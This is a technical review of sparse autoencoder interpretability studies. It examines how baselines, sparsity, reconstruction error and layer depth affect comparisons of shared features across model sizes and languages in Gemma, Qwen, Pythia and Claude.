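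Suppose that 20 features are active on an English sentence, 20 on its French translation, and 10 on both. The union has 20 + 20 − 10 = 30 features, so the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. This does not show that the model processes a third of the sentence in a shared way, because some features may be active on every sentence in the test, perhaps because all the sentences follow the same template. If there are five such features, two sentences with nothing else in common, also with 20 active features each, would have an overlap of 5/35, or 0.14. This unrelated-text baseline accounts for a good part of the 0.33.

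The baseline depends on L0. With the same five ever-present features, it is 5/15, or 0.33, when 10 features are active per sentence, and 5/195, or 0.03, when 100 features are active. The baseline can vary considerably even within a narrow range of L0. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which compared Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B, used 16k SAEs with an L0 between 10 and 20 on every layer. If one model's SAE had an L0 of 10 and another's had an L0 of 20, five ever-present features would give baselines of 0.33 and 0.14.

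L0 also changes the overlap between texts that do share a meaning. In another made-up example, a sentence and its translation share most of their strongest features but few of their weaker ones. An SAE with an L0 of 10 might find 8 shared features, for an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. An SAE for the same model with an L0 of 50 might find 20, for an overlap of 20/80, or 0.25.

Gemma Scope 2 partly solves the problem of ever-present features, because none of its features is active on more than 10% of tokens. A feature active on a fraction *f* of tokens is active on both of two random tokens with probability *f*². If no *f* exceeds 0.1, the expected number of shared features is at most a tenth of the L0. With 20 active features per token, that is at most two shared features, or an overlap of about 0.05. This protection largely disappears when researchers count every feature that is active anywhere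 in a text. If tokens are treated as independent, a feature active on 10% of them has an 88% chance of being active somewhere in a 20-token sentence. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* compared averaging over a text's tokens with using only the last token, and only the last token clearly separated the conditions from their baselines.

When two models have different baselines, their ranking can depend on whether we subtract the baseline or divide by it. If a small model has an overlap of 0.33 against a baseline of 0.14, and a large model 0.50 against 0.25, the large model has the greater difference (0.25 versus 0.19) but the smaller ratio (2.0 versus 2.4). Publishing each model's overlap and baseline lets readers check whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

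Even a well-controlled overlap score is only loosely related to similarity in meaning. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, applied the formula to Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, using sentences like "This is a robin." The scores were no better than ordinary similarity between activation vectors at recovering human categories such as birds, and were essentially unrelated to people's judgments of how typical a bird each one is. When the researchers added adjectives to nouns, some of the noun's original features switched off, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel and should have the shovel features plus some for yellow. This is unavoidable with TopK SAEs when the number of active features is fixed, because every new feature displaces an old one. So a drop in overlap need not mean that the model represents two texts as less similar in meaning.

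### Reconstruction quality

If one SAE leaves 15% of the variance unexplained and another leaves 35%, comparing their features misses a large part of the second model's activations. Even very large SAEs leave a lot out. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with about 10% of the computing power.

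Researchers cannot match width, L0 and FVU at once. If a larger model needs more features for the same error, its FVU will be higher at equal width and L0. Raising its L0 to match FVU would change the overlap scores, and widening its dictionary would change the features. A lower FVU also doesn't guarantee better features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own feature, but researchers would learn nothing from it. The practical choice is to match width and L0 and report FVU next to every result.

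Measuring the error separately for each kind of text is worthwhile because SAE errors are far from random. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 tokens. A linear function of the activation predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in error size. Larger SAEs also failed mostly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

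Engels and colleagues then split the error vector into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it cannot. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size across dictionary widths at a given L0. Wider SAEs reduced only the predictable part, which apparently includes features that the narrower ones had not learned. So widening an SAE to any published width will probably still leave some of its error.

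Comparisons between languages depend on where each SAE's reconstruction error falls. If the small model's SAE has most of its error on French tokens and the large model's SAE has its error spread evenly across languages, the small model will seem to share fewer features between English and French, regardless of how many it actually shares. An average FVU over mostly English text would not show the problem.

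### Depth

Comparing layers with the same number is usually a mistake. Layer 24 is about halfway through Gemma 3 12B (the 25th of 48 layers) but just before the output in Gemma 3 1B (the 25th of 26). The last layers of a model specialise in predicting the next token, which is why Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 SAEs five sixths of the way through. A comparison at layer 24 would probably show more abstract features in the 12B model even if both models went through the same stages of processing.

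There is good evidence for using relative depth instead. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they listed the ten texts whose activations were closest to those of a given text. For an article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B agreed on seven of the ten, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. The list for layer 30 of the Llama model had ten different texts, six of which were also listed for layer 40 of the Gemma model. For every pair of models, layers at proportionally similar depths tended to agree more than other layers.

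The match is not exact, though. Layer 10 of the Llama model is 31% of the way through its 32 layers, while layer 20 of the Gemma model is 48% of the way through its 42. Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence of stages as "stretched and squeezed" to fit each model. Anyone comparing two Gemma sizes can use the same nearest-neighbor test, which needs no SAEs, to check whether layers at equal relative depth are each other's best match.

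### Training text and random seeds

SAEs learn the features that are common in their training text, so two SAEs trained on different text will differ even if the models are identical. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that any two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

The base-model SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 avoid this problem because Google trained them all on the same kind of text, drawn from the distribution of Gemma 3's pretraining data. The SAEs for the instruction-tuned models still have it, because Google trained each one partly on its own model's replies, and the 27B model's replies were presumably more varied than the 270M model's. The base models are therefore the safer choice for comparing sizes.

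Results vary with the random seed, and this variation sets the noise level for any comparison. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, results for a single combination of model and expansion factor typically varied by 1% to 3% between seeds. With only one seed per combination, the decline from 9.4% to 7.9% across expansion factors could have been mistaken for a real trend. Many comparisons between published SAEs use just one seed per model, so a small difference between two sizes is very weak evidence of a real effect.

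### A controlled test on Gemma Scope 2

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* already has many of these controls. It compares three sizes of Gemma 3 at every layer, using SAEs of equal width and similar L0, and includes baselines. It also varies the width and L0, but only on the 27B model. At its main width of 16k, the expansion factor falls from 14 for the 1B model to 3 for the 27B model, so a fuller test would vary the width at every size, which could be done with the published SAEs.

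1. Choose the measure before looking at any results. For sharing between languages, this could be the overlap between an English sentence and its translation, measured at the last token. The baseline would be the overlap between the same English sentence and an unrelated sentence in the other language, of similar length and style.

2. Take the base versions of all five models and the residual-stream SAEs at the four depths that Google chose. Use the nearest-neighbor test to check that the layers correspond.

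3. Run all twelve combinations of width and target L0 at each depth, which makes 240 SAEs. For each one, record the actual L0 and the FVU on the test sentences, separately for each language. If the actual L0 differs between models, estimate each model's overlap at a common value by interpolating between its three settings. Gao and colleagues interpolated in a similar way to compare SAE designs that cannot hit an exact L0.

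4. Compare the five models at equal width, once for each of the four widths.

5. Compare them again at roughly equal expansion factors. The widths rise in steps of four, so an exact match for all five models is impossible, but using the next width up for the three largest models comes fairly close:

| Comparison | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 16k (26) | 16k (14) | 65k (26) | 65k (17) | 65k (12) |
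| Middle | 65k (102) | 65k (57) | 262k (102) | 262k (68) | 262k (49) |
| Wide | 262k (410) | 262k (228) | 1m (410) | 1m (273) | 1m (195) |

The numbers in brackets are expansion factors. Within each row they now differ by a factor of about two instead of eight, and they no longer fall steadily as the models get larger. The 270M and 4B models give the cleanest comparison because their expansion factors match exactly in all three rows. The 4B model's activation vector is four times as long, and its dictionaries are four times as large.

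6. Repeat the measurement on the SAEs that Google trained from other random seeds. The spread between them is only a rough guide to the noise at other widths and L0s. Treat any difference between model sizes that is smaller than this spread as no difference.

If translation overlap relative to its baseline rises with model size at both equal width and equal expansion factor, dictionary width probably doesn't explain the rise. If it rises at equal width but is flat or falls at equal expansion factor, the larger models may look more abstract only because their dictionaries were too small for them. A result that holds at only one depth or one L0 needs to be explained before it counts as an effect of size. The 240 SAEs come from five models, so even a very consistent trend has only five data points.

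## Do small and large models of one family contain the same features?

To compare how abstract two models' features are, it helps to know which features correspond. If Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B each have a dog feature, a researcher could test both on *puppy*, *hound* and *chien*. But the numbering of SAE features is arbitrary, so a shared number doesn't indicate a match, and some features may have no counterpart. Researchers have therefore developed ways to pair features. In Gemma 2, the paired features are much more alike than expected by chance, but the pairing leaves out most features, probably including many of the abstract ones.

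### Pairing features by what activates them

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) describe how to match SAE features between models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran the same text through two models and recorded how strongly every SAE feature activated on every token. They then matched each feature in one SAE to the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. This works only if both models split text into the same tokens, as models in one family usually do.

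Suppose a small model has one feature for *dog* and another for *puppy*, while a larger model has a single feature that responds to both words. Both of the small model's features will correlate best with that one feature, and many-to-one pairing matches them both to it. One-to-one pairing allows each feature only one partner, so the *puppy* feature ends up with a poor match or none.

We can also check whether the paired features are arranged alike in the two models. We cannot compare the features' directions number by number, because the two activation spaces have different numbers of dimensions and no shared coordinates. Lan and colleagues instead used two measures of whether the features relate to each other in the same way in both models.

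Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between features in one model with the distances between the matching features in another. In a made-up example, the distances in the small model are 0.6 between king and queen, 1.3 between queen and bread, and 1.4 between king and bread. In the large model they are 0.5, 1.3 and 1.2. King and queen are closest together in both models, but the longest distance is between king and bread in the small model and between queen and bread in the large one. The RSA score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, which is 0.5 here. A score of 1 would mean that the distances come in the same order in both models.

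Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) is less strict. It starts with two tables of feature directions, one per model, with each pair of features on the same row, and discards the dimensions along which the rows barely vary. It then finds a weighted sum of each table's columns so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the rows. It repeats this for further, independent weighted sums, and the SVCCA score is the average of the correlations. A score of 1 means that rotating and stretching one set of directions turns it into the other, apart from the discarded dimensions.

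Neither score means much without a baseline, so Lan and colleagues also shuffled the pairs at random and computed the scores again.

### What the scores show

Lan and colleagues mostly compared models of similar size, such as Pythia 70M and 160M, or Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Nearly all pairs of layers after the first were more similar than the random baseline, and the middle layers were the most alike. As a control, they trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia 70M with randomized weights. Only about 1% of the feature pairs between these SAEs and those for the real model passed the quality filters, and the similarity scores were very low. The similarity between trained models therefore seems to reflect what they learned, not just regularities in the text.

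Lan and colleagues also compared two sizes of Gemma 2, using SAEs with 16,384 features each. Layer 11 of the 2B model and layer 21 of the 9B model had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. Their RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs.

*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) studied the same two models in more detail. It paired features one-to-one by repeatedly taking the most strongly correlated remaining pair. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 for layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model (58% and 48% of the way through). Other pairs of middle layers scored between 0.64 and 0.71. Early layers scored about 0.35, and layer 39 of the 9B model, close to the output, averaged 0.37. Random pairs never averaged above 0.034. Many-to-one pairing lowered the peak to 0.69.

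RSA followed the same pattern but reached only 0.22. Part of the reason may be that most feature directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the distances between them are almost equal and their order is mostly noise. Still, 0.22 is far too low to show that the two models arrange their concepts identically.

The activations matched best in other layers. After Son and colleagues removed features for punctuation and similar tokens, the average correlation between paired features was highest, at 0.74, for layer 22 of the 2B model and layer 39 of the 9B model. Near the output, the two models have features that respond to the same tokens but are arranged differently, so whether the layers count as similar depends on the measure.

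### Groups of features for one concept

Both teams also scored groups of features for a single topic, such as emotions or countries, by selecting features whose strongest tokens matched a list of keywords. In Lan and colleagues' comparison of Pythia 70M and 160M, the emotion features had an SVCCA score of 0.83, against 0.15 after shuffling. Son and colleagues combined two topics at a time, either by pooling the two groups of features or by using two-word phrases such as "happy child":

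| Topics | Layer in 2B | Layer in 9B | SVCCA, matched pairs | SVCCA, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion and time, pooled | 10 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Nature and people, pooled | 10 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Country and people, pooled | 10 | 19 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Emotion and time, phrases | 6 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Emotion and time, phrases | 6 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

The country and people features scored lower than shuffled pairs. Son and colleagues suggest that the models rarely group these topics together in training, while nature and people go together naturally. This explanation is not very convincing, since ordinary text is full of people from particular countries. The tests also used different layers. Both successful pooled tests compared layer 10 of each model, while the failed one compared layer 10 of the smaller model with layer 19 of the larger. Using layer 19 should have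 helped, because it is much closer in relative depth to the smaller model's layer 10 than the larger model's layer 10 is.

The small number of features may better explain the score of 0.03 for countries. When Lan and colleagues compared Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, countries were the only one of six topics whose score was not clearly higher than after shuffling (0.39 against 0.17), and that group had just 21 pairs. In such a small group, a few bad matches can greatly lower the score. The 0.03 is therefore weak evidence that the two sizes of Gemma 2 represent countries differently.

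### What the scores leave out

These results are good evidence that the 2B and 9B models share a lot of content, but they do not show whether the 9B model's features are more abstract. Both teams searched for pairs using web text, and Lan and colleagues' text was almost entirely English. If the 2B model had a feature for the English word *dog* and the 9B model had one for dogs in any language, the two would be active on nearly the same tokens in English text, so the method would pair them and count the match as a similarity.

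The filters make this worse. Lan and colleagues kept a pair only if the two features shared a keyword among their five strongest tokens. This works well for features tied to particular words. In the emotion group from Pythia 70M, four of the 24 features responded to *free*, four to *pain* and three to *smile*. A feature for a more general idea may have five unrelated words as its strongest tokens and be filtered out. The team also removed features that were strongest on punctuation, and this raised the scores considerably. They acknowledge that some of these features may not be noise, because a model can gather information about the preceding words at a punctuation mark. A feature for the meaning of a whole sentence could easily be strongest on its full stop.

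Many-to-one pairs may also indicate abstraction. If several features of the small model correlate best with one feature of the large model, that feature may be more general, like the one for both *dog* and *puppy*. Lan and colleagues treated such pairs as noise and removed them from their main results. For layer 3 of Pythia 70M and layer 5 of Pythia 160M, this cut the pairs from 8,170 to 4,796, out of 32,768 features. Counting many-to-one pairs in each direction could help test this, though a dictionary that is too narrow for the large model could produce the same pattern by merging concepts.

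Lan and colleagues typically kept about 20% of the feature pairs. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, that is about 3,300, and the SVCCA score of 0.70 describes only those. The other 13,000 could be the same in both models, completely different or too rare to match. The team used only 22,500 tokens for Gemma. At an L0 of 50, an average feature would be active on about 70 of them, and a rare one might never appear. So this test, like a narrow dictionary, would miss many of the larger model's rare concepts.

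Unmatched features don't show that two models differ, because SAEs trained on the same model also have many unmatched features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites research by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features matched between large SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds. The overlap was higher for smaller models and smaller dictionaries. In a similar test by Lan and colleagues on Pythia 70M, the SVCCA score for the same layer averaged only 0.376. They trained those SAEs on little text, so 0.376 is probably too low a ceiling for Gemma. The 0.73 between the two sizes of Gemma would be near the ceiling if two Gemma 2 2B SAEs with different seeds scored 0.75, but well below it if they scored 0.95.

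The scores would also be hard to compare across more than two sizes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examined a related similarity measure and found that the highest score over all pairs of layers rises with the number of layers, even when the data are random numbers. After correcting for this, the paper found no systematic increase in measures of overall similarity as models grew. In Son and colleagues' study, random pairs scored too low for this effect to explain the 0.73. But if another pair of Gemma models scored 0.78, the difference could easily come from having more layers to choose from.

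SVCCA and RSA here compare only the decoder directions, not the encoder, which determines when a feature is active. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studied models up to the size of Pythia 70M and found that the encoders of two SAEs could differ even when their decoders agreed, so an SAE moved from one seed to another failed badly without a correction for rotation. Pairing features by activation partly accounts for the encoder. These methods don't test whether the model uses a feature, which depends heavily on the SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) analyzed 3.9 million features from six models, including Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found bigger differences between families of SAEs than between model sizes within a family.

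### Moving features from a small model to a large one

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved the small model's whole SAE into the large model instead of pairing two dictionaries. They learned two maps between the models' residual streams, one in each direction. Each map multiplies the activation vector by a matrix and adds a constant. They trained the maps to predict one model's activations from the other's on the same text, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other.

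To use the small model's SAE on the large model, we map the large model's activation down, apply the SAE and map the result back up. All of this collapses into a single new SAE for the large model:

$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc}\,P_{\downarrow} \qquad\qquad W'_{dec} = P_{\uparrow}\,W_{dec}$$

Here *P*<sub>↓</sub> and *P*<sub>↑</sub> are the matrices of the two maps, and the offsets change accordingly. Each feature keeps its index, so the features don't need to be paired.

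For Gemma 2, the team mapped activations between the 2B and 9B models at a point about three quarters of the way through each. They first checked the maps by starting a text in one model and finishing it in the other. Feeding the 9B model's activations into the last layers of the 2B model gave a prediction error (cross-entropy loss) 8% higher than the 2B model's alone. In the other direction, the error was 39% higher than the 9B model's alone. Mapping the 9B model's activations down to the 2B model's 2,304 numbers and back raised the 9B model's error by 13%, so the larger model uses information that this map cannot fit into the smaller vector.

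The transferred SAE left 42% of the variance unexplained (FVU 0.42) on the 9B model, compared with 21% on its original 2B model, at almost the same L0. Son and colleagues had suggested that people could develop interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model, but an SAE with this much error is poorly suited to that. A transferred SAE is still a useful starting point for training. For Pythia, a transferred SAE that was trained further explained about 90% of the variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch.

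Chen and colleagues then asked which kinds of feature transfer best. They had a language model rewrite sentences from web text five times each, keeping the grammar but changing the meaning. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They labelled a feature structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and semantic otherwise. To score the transfer, they multiplied a feature's activation on each token by how much the feature favored the token that came next, and correlated these products between the two models.

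Between GPT-2 Small and Medium, most structural features transferred fairly well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. Pythia and Gemma showed roughly the same pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings, while their basic handling of grammar stays about the same.

If so, the larger model's additional features would be narrower, not more abstract. But the experiment cannot confirm this, because it tested only features from the small model's dictionary and so left out any that only the large model has. The labels are also rough. One feature counted as semantic in Pythia 70M responds to words ending in "-bility", which is a matter of spelling. The researchers also note that structural features are active more often, so training a map to minimize squared error favors preserving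 them. Some of the semantic features that transferred badly may have been too rare for the map to learn.

An experiment on output languages supports the same conclusion. For each of 20 European languages, the team computed a vector that pushes a model to answer English prompts in that language, then mapped it between the two Gemma models. The 2B model's German vector made the 9B model answer in German 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the 9B model's own vector. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. The vectors transferred better for languages common in web text, which the team also used to train the maps. The Greek failure may therefore be due more to the map than to how the 9B model represents Greek. The 9B model's own vectors were also sometimes unreliable. Its French vector worked 9% of the time, compared with 69% for the one from the 2B model.

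A feature that transfers successfully may not have exactly the same effect in the new model. In GPT-2 Small, one feature made a later part of the model attend more to the first token. After transfer to GPT-2 Medium, it still did this in one place but had the opposite effect in another.

### Do the larger model's features work better?

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how useful features from models of different sizes are for classifying texts. They trained simple classifiers on Gemma Scope features from Gemma 2 2B, 9B and the instruction-tuned 9B, for example to recognize prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. They chose the SAEs with an L0 closest to 100 at about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model. For each text, they summed each feature's activations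 over all tokens and, in the version they recommend, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1.

Features from the 9B models scored higher, with an average F1 above 0.85. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are correctly flagged with the share of relevant texts that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1. Features from the middle layers scored slightly higher than those from early or late layers. Wider dictionaries lowered the scores.

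This is a well-matched comparison, but a better classifier could use a larger number of specific features rather than more abstract ones. The 9B model's activations may also contain more information about the texts. Training a classifier directly on each model's activations would help separate these explanations, but the published baseline is an average over all three models.

The "transferability" in the title covers languages, images, and the use of one model's features to predict another's behavior. The multilingual tests used only the 9B models, so they don't show the effect of size. In the behavior test, the instruction-tuned 9B model answered factual questions, some with a misleading passage attached, and another model graded the answers. Classifiers then predicted from the input alone whether the answer would be right. When the question came with the correct passage, F1 scores were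 above 0.80, and classifiers using the 2B model's features did nearly as well as those using the 9B model's own, and sometimes better.

This suggests that the small model represents much of what makes a question easy or hard for the large one. Gallifant and colleagues see this as a promising sign that small models could be used to monitor larger ones. However, they trained a separate classifier on each model's features and did not match features between the models, so the two classifiers may have relied on quite different features.

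### Training one dictionary on both models

Training one dictionary on several models avoids the need to pair their features afterwards. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models of about a billion parameters from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), with a separate encoder and decoder for each. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did, and its features' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separate SAEs paired after training. The method could also be used on several sizes of one family, but its training rewards features from one model that help to reconstruct another's activations. Because training itself produces some of the agreement, the agreement is a poor measure of how much two models naturally share.

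Crosscoders are better suited to finding differences. A crosscoder is also a single dictionary trained on two models, but researchers can use it to identify features that belong to only one of them, because such a feature has a strong direction in one model and almost none in the other. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one and counted 18,940 shared features, 3,226 found only in the dense model and 910 found only in the mixture of experts. These counts depend on the threshold used to separate shared features from exclusive ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applied crosscoders to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of activations.

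Neither study compared two sizes of one family. A crosscoder for Gemma 3 1B and 12B would identify features that only the larger model appears to have. Researchers could then test whether those features respond to the same meaning in new wordings or languages.

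## Do larger models use more of the same features across languages?

The idea that larger models share more features between languages became prominent in March 2025, when Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. Open tests have since found plenty of sharing in Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, but no clear increase with size.

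### Anthropic's experiment

The evidence is in a longer paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers first asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced the features that led to each answer with a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all of the model's MLP blocks. Some features represented the operation (finding an antonym), some represented the word "small", and others tracked the language. In the parts of the process that the team labelled multilingual, 20 of 27 features were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

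They then changed one part at a time. When they suppressed the antonym features and switched on synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Swapping the early features that detect the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym experiment used an unnaturally high six times the features' normal activation, but the model switched at about four times in every language. These experiments are stronger evidence of sharing than an overlap score because they show that the model uses the same features for the same purpose in three languages, but they cover only one model and one kind of question.

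To see how general the sharing was, the team took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version, then computed the Jaccard overlap between these feature sets for each paragraph, layer and pair of languages, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were shared more across languages.

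Claude 3.5 Haiku's features overlapped more across languages than the smaller model's, and the increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese. English and French use the same alphabet and spell many words alike, so some of their overlap could come from spelling. The extra overlap with Chinese is better evidence of shared meaning.

Still, this was not a controlled test of size. Anthropic did not name the smaller model or give either model's parameter count, and the two may have been trained on different data. Each model also had its own dictionary of features, and Anthropic did not report whether the dictionaries matched in width or L0.

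The "more than twice" figure is also hard to interpret because Anthropic did not say which layers or languages it covers, or whether it accounts for the baseline. For example, the smaller model could have an overlap of 0.10 against a baseline of 0.04, and Haiku 0.22 against 0.16. Haiku's overlap would then be more than twice as high, but both models would exceed their baselines by 0.06. The baseline is probably substantial, because the team counted every feature active anywhere in a paragraph.

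Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) reported in *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal research notes from Anthropic, that feature overlap between translations rises as the texts get longer. One possible reason is that weak or irrelevant activations coincide more often in longer texts. Another is that the model gradually builds a fuller representation of what a text is about, which depends less on the language.

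To separate these explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of English and French versions of a paragraph, then the last sentences, which were about as long. The last sentences overlapped more, while in unrelated paragraphs the first sentences did. Accidental activations should have affected first and last sentences equally in both cases, so the results favor the second explanation. The gap in overlap between two models could therefore depend on the length of the test paragraphs, for example if a larger model needs fewer words to build up the same representation. Jermyn and Gurnee did not compare model sizes.

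### Changing one property of a sentence at a time

The closest open test is Sripad Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, which measured feature overlap in three sizes of Gemma 3 before testing the labels of individual features. Karne used 300 English sentences from news stories, children's books and travel guides, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a fixed rule converts one to the other, so Karne could change the alphabet and keep every word the same.

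Each sentence was also paired with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged, but only 71% of the Serbian ones.

The design is factorial, which means that it varies several properties in different combinations to separate their effects. Karne recorded the features active on the last token of each sentence and computed the overlap at every layer. These are the averages over all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B:

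| Sentences compared | What differs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Alphabet | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | Alphabet, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | All of these, and meaning | 0.13 |

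The fourth row is the most important because its two sentences share only their meaning. If both sentences activate the same number of features, an overlap of 0.39 means that 56% of the features active on one are also active on the other, compared with 23% for unrelated sentences. The overlap peaked at 0.57, or 73% of the features, in the lower-middle layers.

In the other rows, changing the alphabet reduced the overlap least, although Serbian takes more tokens to write in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. The difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap. Changing the language reduced the overlap more than paraphrasing within English did. The full effect of changing language may be larger, since Serbian and Russian are closely related and have many similar words.

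Using only the last token makes the results easier to interpret than Anthropic's whole-paragraph count, but it misses many features for individual words. The last token of a sentence is usually a full stop, and the features active there reflect information about the sentence as a whole.

Karne then repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 1B and 12B, using 16k-wide SAEs with a low L0 for every model and matching layers by relative depth. At all three sizes, changing the alphabet reduced the overlap less than changing the language did, and the overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases was well above its baseline. The 1B model's results varied more from layer to layer. Karne concluded that the pattern holds across model sizes and did not report that sharing increases with size. The paper gives average overlaps only for the 27B model and shows the others as curves on a graph.

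The baselines were nearly identical across the three sizes, so L0 probably did not differ enough to distort the comparison. A twofold gap in raw overlap, like Anthropic's, seems unlikely here. If the 1B model had less than half the 27B model's overlap, its average would be below 0.20, which is not well above the baseline of about 0.13. A twofold gap in the excess over the baseline is harder to rule out. If the 1B model averaged 0.26, it would be at twice its baseline but have only half the 27B model's excess.

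The equal dictionary widths may also have biased this test towards finding an increase, since a 16k dictionary could be narrow enough to make the 27B model look more language-agnostic than it is.

Karne's robustness checks, which used other SAEs, show why the overlap levels from different studies are not comparable:

- On the 27B model, SAEs with 262k features instead of 16k gave lower overlaps throughout. The shape of the curves across layers and the order of the comparisons barely changed.
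- SAEs with a higher L0 produced larger and noisier sets of active features, but again the order was the same.
- On Llama 3.1 8B, with 32k-wide SAEs from Llama Scope, the overlap between the two Serbian alphabets averaged 0.48 instead of 0.73. Overlaps were lower in the other comparisons too. The English–Russian overlap still peaked in the middle of the network, well above its baseline.

Llama's lower numbers are not evidence that it shares fewer features across languages than Gemma, because its SAEs had a different width, training method and number of active features. The first check shows that a wider dictionary lowers the overlap even within a single model.

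### Two sizes of Qwen

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) gave five models 250 grade-school math problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages. That left 151 problems for Qwen3 1.7B and 202 for Qwen3 4B, the only two of the five from the same family.

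The researchers trained their own TopK SAEs on activations from the solutions, with an expansion factor of 4 and 128 active features per token for every model. Solutions in different languages do not line up word for word, so they compared tokens at the same distance from the end of each solution. They measured sharing as the fraction of the 128 active features that the two tokens had in common.

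They also tested whether the shared features had the same effect in both languages. They replaced the strengths of the shared features in one language with those from the other and measured the change in the model's next-token prediction (the KL divergence). They subtracted the change caused by a similar swap within one language, then divided by the number of shared features. A lower result means the features are more interchangeable.

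Qwen3 1.7B has 28 layers and the 4B model has 36, so these are their results at matching relative depths:

| Relative depth | Features shared, 1.7B | Features shared, 4B | Disruption per shared feature, 1.7B | Disruption per shared feature, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 11.5% | 15.5% | 42.0 | 7.0 |
| 71–72% | 13.4% | 20.3% | 43.2 | 15.5 |
| 78–79% | 19.1% | 20.8% | 26.5 | 11.0 |
| 89% | 40.2% | 40.0% | 8.1 | 7.7 |
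| 96–97% | 62.4% | 51.4% | 8.5 | 6.5 |

The disruption figures are in thousandths. The 4B model shared slightly more features at the earlier depths and fewer near the output, so size had no consistent effect. Bogdanov and Huang also describe the two models as tracking each other closely.

The disruption columns give more support to the idea that size matters. At all five depths, the 4B model's shared features were more interchangeable between languages, by a wide margin at the first three. The larger model may share features in a more useful way, even if it doesn't share more of them. But the comparison covers only two models, tested on different sets of problems. A model that assigns a higher probability to its predicted next token could also be harder to disrupt, whatever its features are like.

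Differences between families were far larger. Among three models similar in size to Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B shared 87% to 96% of its features across languages, Llama 3.2 3B shared 4% to 6%, and Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, shared 1% to 17%.

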